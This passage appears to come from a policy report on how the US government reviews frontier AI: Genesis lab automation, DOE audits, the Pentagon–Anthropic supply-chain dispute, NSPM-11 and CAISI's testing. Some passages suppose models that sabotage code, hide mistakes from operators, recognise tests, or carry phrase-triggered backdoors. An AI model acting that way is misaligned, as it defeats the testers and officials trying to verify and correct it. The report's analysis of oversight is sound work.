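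The person responsible for the system would then fill in the high-impact checklist. If the robots handled a pathogen, the system should probably count as high-impact, and the chief AI officer would receive test results and an impact assessment before deciding whether to approve it. If they handled harmless soil bacteria, the system might well not count as high-impact, and the officer would have nothing to approve, even though the same model and robots might be able to handle something more dangerous.

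The biosafety committee would review the organisms, the containment and the staff's training. It normally works from a description of experiments that people have planned, but in this laboratory the model would choose many of the experiments after the review. The committee could limit the robots to an approved list of organisms and procedures, and engineers could build that limit into their control software. However, the list could still permit ten genetic changes that look harmless individually but together make a microbe resistant to antibiotics.

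Several people would have signed by this point, all of them employees of the department, the contractor or the company, and each would have examined part of the arrangement. Only the chief AI officer's review is designed to cover the model and its use together, and it might never happen. Nobody else has to state, with evidence, that this model is safe enough to direct these robots, as a safety case would.

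#### Who outside would know

The company would know, and it might be the most useful outsider. Its filters could block a dangerous request, and it could cut off the connection from its servers. It would lose that power if the laboratory ran a copy of the model on its own machines, as Los Alamos does with OpenAI's models on Venado. The company would also be reluctant to annoy an important customer.

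The White House budget office might learn of the project from the department's yearly inventory of AI uses, much of which is public. If the experiments involved certain especially dangerous pathogens or toxins, the laboratory would have to register with the federal health or agriculture authorities. Those authorities would judge whether the laboratory could handle the agents safely and keep them secure, but they would not evaluate the AI model.

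Neither the Genesis order nor the December policy requires the laboratory to inform Congress, CAISI or its neighbours before switching on the connection. Officials could tell them voluntarily. Otherwise, a determined outsider would probably have to find the project in an inventory after it had started.

#### The unfinished biology rules

The committee would also have incomplete federal guidance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered tighter oversight of dangerous biological research, including "gain-of-function" work, which can make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. He directed the White House science office to replace a withdrawn policy on such research, revise the rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and propose ways to govern research that receives no federal funding.

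Sokhansanj and Arnold reported in December 2025 that two federal funders had banned money for gain-of-function research, but that several of the other updates remained unfinished. They see Genesis as a good reason to finish them, because AI and laboratory automation may make it easier to alter dangerous pathogens. Sokhansanj and Arnold also raise a problem that finished rules would not solve. A private scientist could take a model or dataset from the federal platform and do the laboratory work elsewhere, and reviewers at the national laboratory would never see those experiments.

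### What auditors have examined

As of early December 2026, neither the department's inspector general nor GAO appears to have published a report on Genesis itself.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) came out three weeks after the Genesis order but did not mention it. It did recommend a comprehensive framework for governing AI across the department, with common standards and measures to reduce risk. Officials replied that they were already developing a strategy and compliance plan.

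The same report gives reason to doubt that the order's security clauses will work smoothly. Some contractors were still assessing their cybersecurity against outdated requirements. Some sites took direction from their local federal office but not from the department's chief information officer, and resisted central initiatives as "unfunded mandates". Genesis requires uniform security standards for outside partners, which the department has not managed to apply to itself. The department also lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees during 2025, leaving fewer people to supervise the contractors who receive over 90% of its money.

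Two later audits relate more closely to Genesis. In January the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy's Pilot Vetting Process* (2026) examined a trial vetting system in the department's international office. That is relevant to deciding whom to trust, but not to how a model behaves. In May the accounting firm KPMG completed the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), which examined whether the department had a working structure for managing its computer systems. The Inspector General's office withheld the report because it contained sensitive information and released only short highlights. There may be good security reasons for that, but outside researchers can't use the findings to judge the Genesis platform.

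The DOE Office of Inspector General may do more work on AI. Its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* names the department's "new and expanding artificial intelligence program" as a focus of oversight. The same request would cut the office's budget from $90 million to $77.4 million. Its staff would fall to 237, a third fewer than the 355 it had in 2025, and they would also have to cover nuclear weapons, loans, environmental clean-up and fraud. The specialists it lists include accountants, fraud examiners and cybersecurity staff. They could check whether the chief AI officer had signed a form, but would probably need outside help to judge whether signing it was a mistake.

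### What the neighbours want to know

Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group near Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has tried to find out how Genesis will affect the laboratory. Livermore announced in July 2026 that it would lead ten of the mission's early projects and take part in nineteen others. The group complains that the laboratory has not disclosed how much money each project will receive, which buildings it will use or whether it will need new construction.

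It wants the department and the laboratory to publish those details, the names of participating companies and any links to classified or nuclear-weapons work before the projects go ahead. About 89% of Livermore's requested 2027 budget is for weapons activities, and the group argues that even basic science there can strengthen the weapons programme. The group is not neutral, since it has campaigned against that programme for decades. But people who live near the laboratory have a practical interest in knowing whether an AI system is planning work with explosives, even if they support nuclear weapons.

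Disclosure alone would not make the group a reviewer, because its members would see only the unclassified part and couldn't order a halt. But they could tell independent scientists and members of Congress what to examine. The group also asks for independent verification of AI used in dangerous nuclear work, with clear rules on when staff may not use it. This would be closer to an actual check, but the proposal does not specify who would do the verifying.

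### How far the laboratories' experience helps

The department has a serious case for reviewing its own work. Its laboratories have handled plutonium, high explosives and radioactive waste for decades, and their engineers are used to considering how experiments could go wrong. Federal safety rules have long allowed workers at these sites to stop a job that puts them in imminent danger. Few AI companies have comparable experience with physical hazards. Sokhansanj and Arnold also consider the department well placed for AI-driven biology, and see Genesis as a chance for the government to learn how to oversee such research. A new outside agency might need years to acquire knowledge that Livermore or Oak Ridge already has.

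That experience should carry over well to the robots, the microbes and the building, but it is less helpful with the model. Plutonium will behave the same way next year, whereas a company can replace the model behind a connection overnight. A worker can see a leaking pipe and stop the job, but may be unable to notice that an AI agent has chosen a dangerous sequence of experiments for a reason it did not reveal. The December policy calls human oversight "paramount" and makes users responsible for checking what AI produces. It is reasonable to expect users to check a report, but checking is difficult in a laboratory designed to run hundreds of experiments without waiting for a person.

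Genesis will also change safety work. IFP explains that one of its challenges is to automate safety analyses and documents at hazardous nuclear facilities, with a target of halving the time spent on planning and paperwork. Tri-Valley CAREs warns that a model could rely on outdated records or sound more certain than it should, and that workers could end up with too little protection. Engineers might use the time they save to inspect equipment, but if managers respond by employing fewer engineers, there will be fewer people to catch such errors.

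Outsiders also helped shape the laboratories' nuclear safety practices. An independent federal board advises on safety at the department's defence nuclear sites, and courts can intervene. In September 2024 a federal judge ruled that the department's nuclear-weapons agency had broken environmental law in planning production of plutonium cores for warheads. The agency must complete a new nationwide review before it handles the relevant nuclear material at its planned plant in South Carolina. The neighbours of an automated biology laboratory could try a similar lawsuit over its waste or emissions, but it is much less clear which law they would use to challenge its choice of AI model.

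## Defence and intelligence contracts: who reviews the models

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies mostly buy their frontier AI, so a company has usually trained and tested a model before officials receive it. The seller could therefore serve as an outside reviewer, which a government that trained its own models would not have. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over how much say a seller should have, and the White House issued rules that left sellers very little say.

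### How the Pentagon buys frontier models

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with AI companies each allowed it to spend up to $200 million but did not commit it to spending that much. The best public account of how such a deal works comes from Anthropic's lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and covered integrating AI across the department.

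Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret projects. The cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new model from Anthropic before approving it for operations. Evaluators gave the model prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its behaviour with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests.

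The Pentagon could therefore reject a model based on evidence before using it. But it was judging a product it wanted, and the tests the court describes were about security and performance.

Anthropic could also see little of what happened next. The commercial version of Claude has filters that can detect a harmful request and sometimes block it. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. There are good reasons to leave out the filters, since they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The same filters could block an army doctor asking about nerve agents.

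Since then the Pentagon has bought more AI, and on stricter terms. Nextgov reported that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. By late 2026 the Pentagon was buying from several competing companies and removing Anthropic's models from its systems.

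### The dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic's terms for military customers already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon wanted it to drop every remaining restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

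In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei raised partly technical concerns about using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. He argued that Claude could not yet conduct such warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible.

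Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later observed in the California case that using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

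Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo in which Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

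#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, and the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts.

On 27 August, Judge Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic did not meet that definition, that the government had punished it for public criticism, and that officials should have let it respond first. She also found that Anthropic could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. By then the government's lawyers had largely dropped the claim that it could, and argued instead that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a future version. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

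Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The court found that the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms rather than its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). In April the same judges had declined to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records their reluctance to manage how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict.

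On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

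#### How fast one instruction travelled

Trump's order of 27 February is also evidence on whether separate federal agencies can check each other. Within about a week, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused a request to use Claude, NNSA had sent Anthropic stop-work orders, and offices in the Commerce Department had removed the company's products. The court's account does not mention any agency making its own assessment of the model first. A president who can get a model withdrawn across the government this quickly could presumably get one adopted just as quickly, including by agencies with the expertise to object.

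However, the agencies' compliance was limited. By April, after Lin had temporarily blocked the order, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. An agency that badly wants a model may find a way to keep it, but that doesn't show it has reviewed the model's dangers.

### Were the usage limits a safety review?

The ban on lethal autonomous warfare resembled a safety review because Anthropic considered whether Claude might kill the wrong people, relied on its own training and test results, concluded that the risk was too high, and refused to sell the model for that purpose. The surveillance ban was mostly about civil liberties, since even a system that made no mistakes could spy on innocent people. Neither ban covered the theft of a model's weights or a model that acts against its operators. Anthropic's terms also permitted offensive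 cyber operations, where a frontier model could do a great deal of damage.

Anthropic would have passed only some of the four tests for a reviewer. It knew more than the Pentagon about the model but not about the battlefield. It could not see what soldiers asked Claude to do, so it depended on the Pentagon to follow the agreed terms. Its only authority came from the contract, because it had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

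The Pentagon did not appoint Anthropic's managers, but it could damage their business. Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Hegseth also told Amodei that he had many other vendors and that none had raised such concerns. A customer with several vendors can choose the one that objects least, much as a sponsor can appoint reviewers who already agree with it.

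Anthropic may at one point have offered something closer to case-by-case review. Michael stated in the litigation that the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone them in real time to request an exception to a ban. People who knew the model would then have judged each risky use beforehand, but this would have been unworkable in a missile attack.

#### The Pentagon's reply

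The Pentagon's main objection was that voters choose the president and Congress, who decide how the armed forces may act, whereas nobody elected Amodei. An aircraft manufacturer does not choose which targets its planes may bomb. If every AI company set its own moral rules for its models, commanders would have to remember which operations each model could be used for. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions.

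Lawfare describes a related worry that a company might build undisclosed guardrails into its product to enforce its private morality, which could endanger soldiers and civilians. Writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

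Much of this is persuasive. Anthropic itself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. A firm's terms of service would be an unreliable way to protect Americans from mass surveillance, because a rival could offer looser terms or the firm could change its own.

The argument concerns who may choose the tool's purpose, but safety also depends on whether the tool works. Even if no rule stops a pilot from flying an aircraft with a cracked wing, the manufacturer should be able to refuse to certify the wing. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a weapon too unreliable to do so would be illegal. But someone has to measure its reliability, and the Pentagon's own lawyers and testers would normally judge the result.

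The fear of hidden behaviour applies to every vendor, so it deserves more attention than it got in the dispute. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the Pentagon's tests can detect tampering, it could have tested each new version of Claude, and Lin noted that the official record contains no explanation of why this would be insufficient. If the tests can't detect tampering, the Pentagon also can't tell whether its models from Google, OpenAI or xAI have been tampered with. Excluding a supplier it distrusts removes one possible source of sabotage but doesn't improve its ability to detect sabotage.

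### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, between the designation and the rulings, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Its first aim is to speed up adoption. It also requires agencies to make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

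Suppose an AI agent plans supply convoys for the army. It is reliable if it produces workable plans under the conditions it was built for, and robust if it still does so when conditions change, such as when an enemy jams half its data. It is steerable if engineers can shape its internal behaviour towards a given goal, such as delivering fuel before spare parts. It is controllable if staff can monitor what it does and correct it.

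Of the four properties, controllability is the most relevant to a model that acts against its operators. A reviewer who took the definition seriously would ask whether staff could still correct a model that was hiding its mistakes from them. But the memorandum sets no minimum level for any of the properties and names no official who must reject a system that lacks them. It also defines "AI incident response", which covers both technical malfunctions and attacks, but never uses the term elsewhere, though the classified annex it orders may.

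#### No off switch for the vendor

NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is meant to guard against a company's managers changing their minds during a war, or a foreign intelligence service breaking into the company and using its controls.

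The rule also weakens a safety mechanism, the developer's ability to recall a faulty model. Suppose a developer sells a model to the Pentagon and discovers three months later, while studying its own copy, that the model sometimes sabotages code it is supposed to repair. The developer could warn the Pentagon and offer a corrected version, but the decision to stop using the old one would belong to officials who might be relying on it that week. NSPM-11 doesn't require them to act on such a warning within a fixed time. A requirement like that would make the developer's knowledge useful while keeping the government in command.

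Companies also have a financial reason to keep quiet. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with firms that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies, including the firms' work as subcontractors. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year, for purposes such as testing, but must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. A single refusal on safety grounds probably would not count as a pattern, but a cautious company might still avoid refusing because it does not know how many refusals would.

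#### Who answers for mistakes

NSPM-11, which replaces the NSM-25 memorandum President Biden signed in October 2024, makes commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz, both based on experience in government. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities policy, considers human responsibility the right basis for governing military AI and sees more continuity than change from NSM-25. He questions whether the people enforcing the policy will respect institutional checks, given how the White House has treated limits on its power.

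This kind of accountability usually works after the event. An army can discipline a colonel who used an AI system recklessly, and the prospect of discipline may make other colonels careful. But a colonel can't examine a model's weights or training, and has to trust whoever approved it.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, is more impressed by that approval process. He describes the government as a large customer for a technology it cannot replicate, and NSPM-11 as an attempt to make that technology trustworthy through standard tests, a dedicated test range, and systems that staff can disconnect when they go wrong. He thinks the memorandum leaves open who decides which uses are acceptable, and wants Congress to settle this by writing the limits into law. He also wants Congress to fund independent evaluation.

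Nguyen also points out that Biden's approach sent frontier models to a civilian standards agency for voluntary tests, while NSPM-11 keeps testing inside the national security agencies and gives no role to CAISI, the civilian agency's current testing office. Testers should have better access under NSPM-11 because they will have clearances and classified networks, but they will be less independent because they will work for the organisations that want to use the models.

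Others judge the change more by its tone. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the new policy of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. They and Horowitz could all be right, since a policy can keep most of its predecessor's principles and still direct officials to move faster.

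#### The missing documents

NSPM-11 leaves most of the detail to later documents, with deadlines of 90 or 120 days.

| Due in 2026 | Document | Who prepares it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Revised directive on autonomous weapons | Pentagon |
| 3 September | Policy on governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and White House budget office |
| 3 September | Classified annex | Not stated |
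| 3 September | Plan for secure computing, including an AI test range | President's science adviser and White House budget office |
| 3 October | Faster procedures for buying new models | Pentagon and intelligence agencies |
| 3 October | Joint strategy for managing AI risk | Pentagon, NSA and director of national intelligence |
| 3 October | Standard testing methods | Pentagon, through the NSA, and director of national intelligence |

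As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published the annex, the risk strategy or the testing methods. Officials may still have met the deadlines, because the annex is secret by design and the agencies send the other two to the White House for review before any publication. Outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished document is late or secret.

The governance policy that NSPM-11 calls for may matter most for safety. The budget office's rules for "high-impact" AI do not cover national security systems, and the new policy is meant to resemble those rules "to the extent appropriate". Until that policy is published, the public can't know whether a model on a classified network has to pass even the modest checks that apply to a civilian one.

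### Directive 3000.09, the nearest thing to a safety review

The Pentagon's overdue Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, already contains something close to a safety review. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A group of senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before the Pentagon develops them and again before it fields them, and a programme stops if they refuse. They consider evidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that its designers have reduced the chance and consequences of failure.

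This procedure has all four parts of a safety review, but everyone who judges the results works for the Pentagon, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The procedure applies to weapons, so a general-purpose model is reviewed only as a component of one. A model that recommends targets to an officer may not need the approval that a drone attacking targets by itself may need, even if the officer accepts nearly every recommendation.

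Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the Pentagon should update its definitions. A narrower definition in the revised directive could exempt systems from senior review even if the review itself remains in place.

Horowitz supports an update because the technology has changed, but notes that its merit depends on its content. The Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set a timetable for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Congress may write some rules itself. A Senate panel had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.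 Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### The Pentagon's own testers

Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it doubted that the armed services would be frank about the faults of weapons they wanted. The president appoints the director, subject to Senate confirmation. The director answers directly to the defence secretary and sends Congress an annual report. A major weapon cannot go into full production until it has completed realistic tests and the director has reported on them.

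Few officials inside a sponsoring department have as much protection, but the defence secretary still controls the office's size. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and to end its contractor support. He justified the cuts in a memo, saying the office duplicated work done elsewhere. Two months later the Pentagon announced its frontier AI agreements.

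The director's power to delay production was designed for ships, aircraft and missiles. An agreement capped at $200 million is well below the usual size of a major weapons programme, and a company can supply a finished chatbot with no production stage to delay. The office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024 but does not appear to have published a judgment on any frontier model the Pentagon has bought.

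#### Good at the job, and still dangerous

Even a fully staffed office would mainly test whether a system helps soldiers do their work. For a model that summarises intelligence reports, operational testers would measure how many important facts it missed, how long it took and whether analysts could spot its errors. These tests are sensible, because a model that does badly on them could get people killed.

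A reviewer concerned with catastrophe would ask whether a spy could copy the same model's weights from the classified network. They would also ask whether the model could act without anyone noticing if the Pentagon let it send orders as well as summaries, and what would happen if every command relied on it and it failed everywhere on the same day.

Rare failures are also hard to find by ordinary testing. Suppose a model makes a particular dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 requests. Testers who try 1,000 requests have about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). If each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users made one such request a day, the mistake would happen about 170 times a day. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000, testers would need to try roughly 30,000 requests without a failure.

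That calculation assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Extra trials would not help if the model could recognise a test, or if somebody had trained it to misbehave only in response to a particular phrase. A reviewer would then need to examine how the company trained the model, which requires the company's cooperation, and to limit what the model can do in case the reviewer misses something.

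#### A committee for AGI

In the defence act for 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study where AI is heading, including towards AGI, and develop policies for adopting such systems, managing their risks and keeping humans able to override them. Its leaders are the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, and its other members are also senior Pentagon officials.

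These officials have the access and rank to get things done, but they are also responsible for making the armed forces stronger, and the act asks them to plan for adopting advanced AI as well as controlling it. They write policy rather than approve individual models, so a company or laboratory would not need their permission before a dangerous training run. Their report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027. If it proposed capability levels at which the Pentagon must stop and obtain outside approval, Congress would have a basis for a law, but would still have to decide who should give that approval.

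## Government testing bodies: CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department

The offices that already examine companies' models are the obvious candidates to approve a government's own training runs. CAISI tests models for the Commerce Department. Since June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, has been responsible for deciding which models are unusually capable in cyber operations. A Senate bill would add a compulsory testing programme at the Energy Department. These arrangements were designed for private companies, and much of the design doesn't work when the developer is another part of the government.

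### CAISI, the civilian tester

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its focus towards national security and foreign models. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

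CAISI gets access to companies' models through voluntary agreements. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 covering testing before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then, CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the Commerce Department removed the web page section about the three new agreements later that month without explanation.

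None of these agreements is with a federal agency that builds AI. The closest is a March 2026 memorandum under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration evaluate models for USAi, a platform where agencies try out and adopt AI. The government is a customer for these models, and CAISI tests them only when invited. If a national laboratory further trained a company's model on classified data, CAISI's agreement with the company would probably not cover the resulting model.

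#### Skill and money

Transformer, a news site on AI policy, says CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But the site also notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. This may mean CAISI found fewer, but companies decide what to include in those documents.

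CAISI has a much smaller budget and staff than the British institute. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026. IFP also counts a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, which brought the 2026 total to about $15 million. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) gives a figure of $10 million, which is probably current because the loan period has ended. That is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts the British staff at more than three times CAISI's.

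IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to do the basics and $84 million to do everything in the administration's AI plan. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. Even with $84 million, CAISI would develop some tests, such as those for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, with the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security. It might therefore have to borrow experts from the Energy Department to examine a dangerous Energy Department model.

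#### An office without a statute

No law establishes CAISI, a gap criticized in the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, and nobody is legally required to act on CAISI's findings. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish it in law. The committee approved the bill unanimously in June, with funding of $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because he couldn't yet say how much the office would need. A month later, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, FedScoop quoted him as saying the incident "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". As of early December 2026, Congress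 does not appear to have passed the bill.

A statute might have prevented the past year's turnover in CAISI's leadership. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

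In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would answer to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who helps lead the Genesis Mission. If the move goes ahead, they would be reviewing Kratsios's project whenever CAISI examined a Genesis model.

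Supporters of the change argue, according to ABC News, that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Its warnings might also reach the president faster. This could well be an improvement for companies' models, because decision-makers have been ignoring CAISI's work on them. For the government's own models, however, the change removes CAISI's main advantage, which was some distance from the agencies that build and buy AI.

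#### The end of public reports

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). Tillipman, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that publication was halted while officials put a new executive order into effect, and that testing continued in private. By the end of the month, Republican Senator Ted Budd had objected in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, which his office announced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In November, ABC News reported that CAISI had still not resumed publication.

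Some joint work is published. In October the data company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the office. Any agency could run DualChem on its own model, but people outside the agency might not learn the score.

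The halt in publication matters more for CAISI than it would for a regulator, because CAISI can't forbid anything. Published findings can still embarrass people and give Congress and journalists something to ask about. Without them, CAISI can influence only officials who choose to listen.

### The NSA and Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order moved the central decision about models like Mythos from the standards agency to the intelligence community. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model. Tillipman recounts that technology leaders got the first signing ceremony cancelled, and that the version Trump signed twelve days later allowed 30 days.

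The procedure starts with a classified benchmark. Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations, and to set a threshold. Such a test might measure whether a model can break into a realistic copy of a company network without help. The NSA's director then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, CISA's director and others at the Pentagon.

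After designation, the developer can voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as banks or utilities that need time to repair their systems. The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise a licence or permit for developing or releasing a model, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

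The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a start date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

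#### Can the NSA designate a government model?

As worded, the order could cover models built by the government. Its benchmark applies to "AI models" without limiting who built them, and Tillipman points out that the NSA's director does not have to wait for a developer's request. If the Energy Department trained a model that could break into power grids, the director could call it a covered frontier model.

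The order can also reasonably be read as applying only to private developers. Its stated policy is to work with the private sector, and its framework is for "AI developers" who "engage the Federal Government", which doesn't naturally describe a federal department. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, law firm lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues read the relevant section as concerned with private development. Still, the text doesn't prohibit officials from testing a government model.

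The larger difficulty is that designation would change almost nothing.

| Step | A company's model | A model that an agency built for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The NSA can test it, usually with the company's help | The NSA can test it if the agency grants access |
| Designation | The director may designate it | The director may probably designate it |
| Early access | The government sees it up to 30 days before trusted partners do | The government already has it, and there may be no release to count back from |
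| Trusted partners | Company and government choose them together | The agency may not want any |
| Refusal | The order creates no power to refuse | The order creates no power to refuse |

A model that a contractor builds for an agency falls in between. The contractor is a developer in the ordinary sense and could volunteer the model for testing, but the agency might own it, classify it and forbid the contractor from showing it to anyone. The unpublished framework may cover this case.

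#### The NSA as a reviewer

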